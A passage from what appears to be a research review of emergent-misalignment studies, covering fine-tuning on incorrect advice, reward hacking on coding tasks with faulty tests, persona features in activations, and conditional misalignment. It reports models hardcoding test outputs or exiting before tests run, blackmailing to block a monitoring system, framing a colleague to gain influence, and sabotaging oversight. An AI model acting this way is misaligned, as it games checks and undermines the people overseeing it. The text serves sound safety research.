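Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, extended the experiment to eight other domains, including health, law and car maintenance. For each domain they generated 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer and two kinds of incorrect answer. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then tested the models on 44 unrelated prompts. Every set of incorrect answers produced broad misalignment, while the correct answers did not. When asked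 for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

Reinforcement learning had the same effect. When Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, the model became increasingly misaligned on other questions. A reward is a single number, so it carries far less information than thousands of written examples. Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

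Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied reward hacking, or earning reward through a flaw in how a task is scored. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The model could pass by ending the program before any test ran or by writing the expected outputs into its code, and the prompt hinted at these tricks. They trained five models this way and measured misalignment as the average of ten scores. One score came from a scenario where the model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a monitoring system, and another from a scenario where it could frame a human colleague so that its employer would expand the AI's role.

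By the end of training, models that had learned to hack did so almost every time, and their misalignment scores had risen to between 0.25 and 0.36. Models that never learned to hack showed no such rise. When the researchers added a line to the training prompt describing hacking as acceptable, models still hacked, but their misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that never learned to.

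All of this is interference in the broad sense, yet most explanations of it start from something that the tasks share.

### A shared persona

One explanation is that the tasks share a trait or persona. If a model learns to give reckless advice about cars, it may become more inclined to act as a reckless character in general. Wang and colleagues looked for such a character in GPT-4o's activations using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many simpler features. They picked out the features that became more active after training on bad advice. One of these, which they call a "toxic persona", controlled misalignment most strongly. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better.

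Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that fine-tuning also weakens some features, and that restoring them can make a misaligned model behave well again. Emergent misalignment may therefore be partly the loss of a good character.

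*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) provides the most direct causal test. Nadaf ran a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on identical answers after prompts that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious. The differences in the model's activations defined a few directions, which were largely the same across four unrelated domains before any harmful training. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers when Nadaf removed these directions from the activations or added them.

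| Treatment | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Narrow fine-tuning | 27.7 |
| Same, with the persona directions removed throughout training | 0.0 |
| Same, with random directions removed instead | 27.5 |
| No fine-tuning, with the persona directions added | Up to 45.4 |

Removing the directions also eliminated the bad advice that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. Removing them may therefore have left the model unable to play any bad character, which would make this a less specific test of misalignment. Removing the directions only after training cut misalignment by about a third. All the results come from one model.

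Many behaviors share a persona of this kind, but the persona does no searching. It changes how the model responds, much as a single setting could make all of a robot's routines run faster. A collection of goal-specific behaviors could have such a setting.

### A shared optimizer or similar contexts

A second explanation is that the model learns to optimize for whatever the scoring rewards. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) comes closest to this with "portable proxy optimization", a broad tendency to organize behavior around the features that an imperfect evaluator rewards most reliably. This would explain why a model that has learned one trick finds new ones in unfamiliar tasks. It explains less well why a model gives malicious answers to casual questions, where there is no score to exploit.

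Another experiment by Jose and Stastny supports the persona explanation over this one. They first trained the model on about 19,000 invented documents that described reward hackers as preferring consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. After the model learned to hack, it gave consequentialist reasons for its answers to ethical questions much more often. Hacking did not have this effect without the documents. Consequentialist answers earned no reward in training, so learning to hack seems to have made them more common because the documents linked the two.

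Such associations can be hard to override. The researchers also trained the model on 56,000 documents that described hacking as compatible with good behavior. The model came to endorse this view, even when challenged. But after it learned to hack, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on misalignment, which was worse than without the documents.

A third explanation is that misbehavior appears when a prompt resembles the training examples. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt described a user who was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

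GPT-4o showed the same pattern when it was trained on insecure code mixed with ordinary conversations. Even when the mixture was 90% insecure code, its misalignment stayed below 0.4% on the standard questions, but it was 25.0% with a prompt that asked for answers in the format of a Python string.

Similar contexts explain when these models misbehave, but don't fully explain what they do. The recipes contained poison and no general bad advice, yet the model also misbehaved outside recipes. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", which combines this explanation with the first. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report evidence compatible with both explanations. They found that narrow fine-tuning shifts activations in moderately to highly similar ways on training prompts and unrelated test prompts. A model's activations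 before fine-tuning also partly predicted which test prompts would lead it to misbehave.

### Where the effect is weak

Misbehavior does not always spread. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to hack rewards on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. They also found that 200 harmless examples could suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. The suppression may be incomplete. After Dubiński and colleagues gave a model with this kind of misalignment 10,000 harmless conversations, it still misbehaved about ten times as often with the Python prompt as without it, although the rate was only 0.41%.

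Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Most of the rapid recovery they saw after retraining disappeared once they controlled for answer length.

In the broadest comparison (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehavior, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They scored each model from 0, for no change, to 1, for the worst possible result. Averages ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size. Ministral also lost general ability, and the fine-tuning method left much of the Qwen model's network untouched, which may explain some of this range.

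Their results also count against a single persona behind all the misbehavior. Many pairs of fine-tuned models had identical misalignment rates on the eight questions that researchers usually ask, but 68% of these pairs differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehavior. Several traits might spread separately, or different base models might associate different traits with the same training. Domingues and colleagues consider the cause unresolved, because researchers have tested the competing explanations on different models and data.

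### Applying the test to language models

These studies show that a disposition can spread to tasks where it earns no reward, which makes shared drives more plausible in agents without a common planner. But they mostly measure malice, deception and bad advice, and Wang and colleagues' definition of misalignment excludes answers that only express a desire for more power. The models also learned their misconduct from one narrow task, whereas the argument about drives concerns habits that are useful across many tasks.

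The scenario about framing a colleague comes closer to meeting the test, since the model stands to gain influence. But the model's job there is to trade, and a larger trading program might help it do that job, so a planner that pursued only its assigned work could also frame the colleague. Meeting the test would require a version in which gaining influence made the model's trading results worse.

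A fuller experiment could adapt the delivery robot example. Researchers would train a language model on many tasks in which requesting extra processors usually helps, then give it tasks in which each request wastes time it needs. If it kept making requests, they could penalize requests in one domain and check whether requests also declined in the others, which would point to a common component. They could then offer an unfamiliar way to obtain processors. If the model worked out how to use it and did worse on its assigned task as a result, it would be behaving like the planner that values charge.
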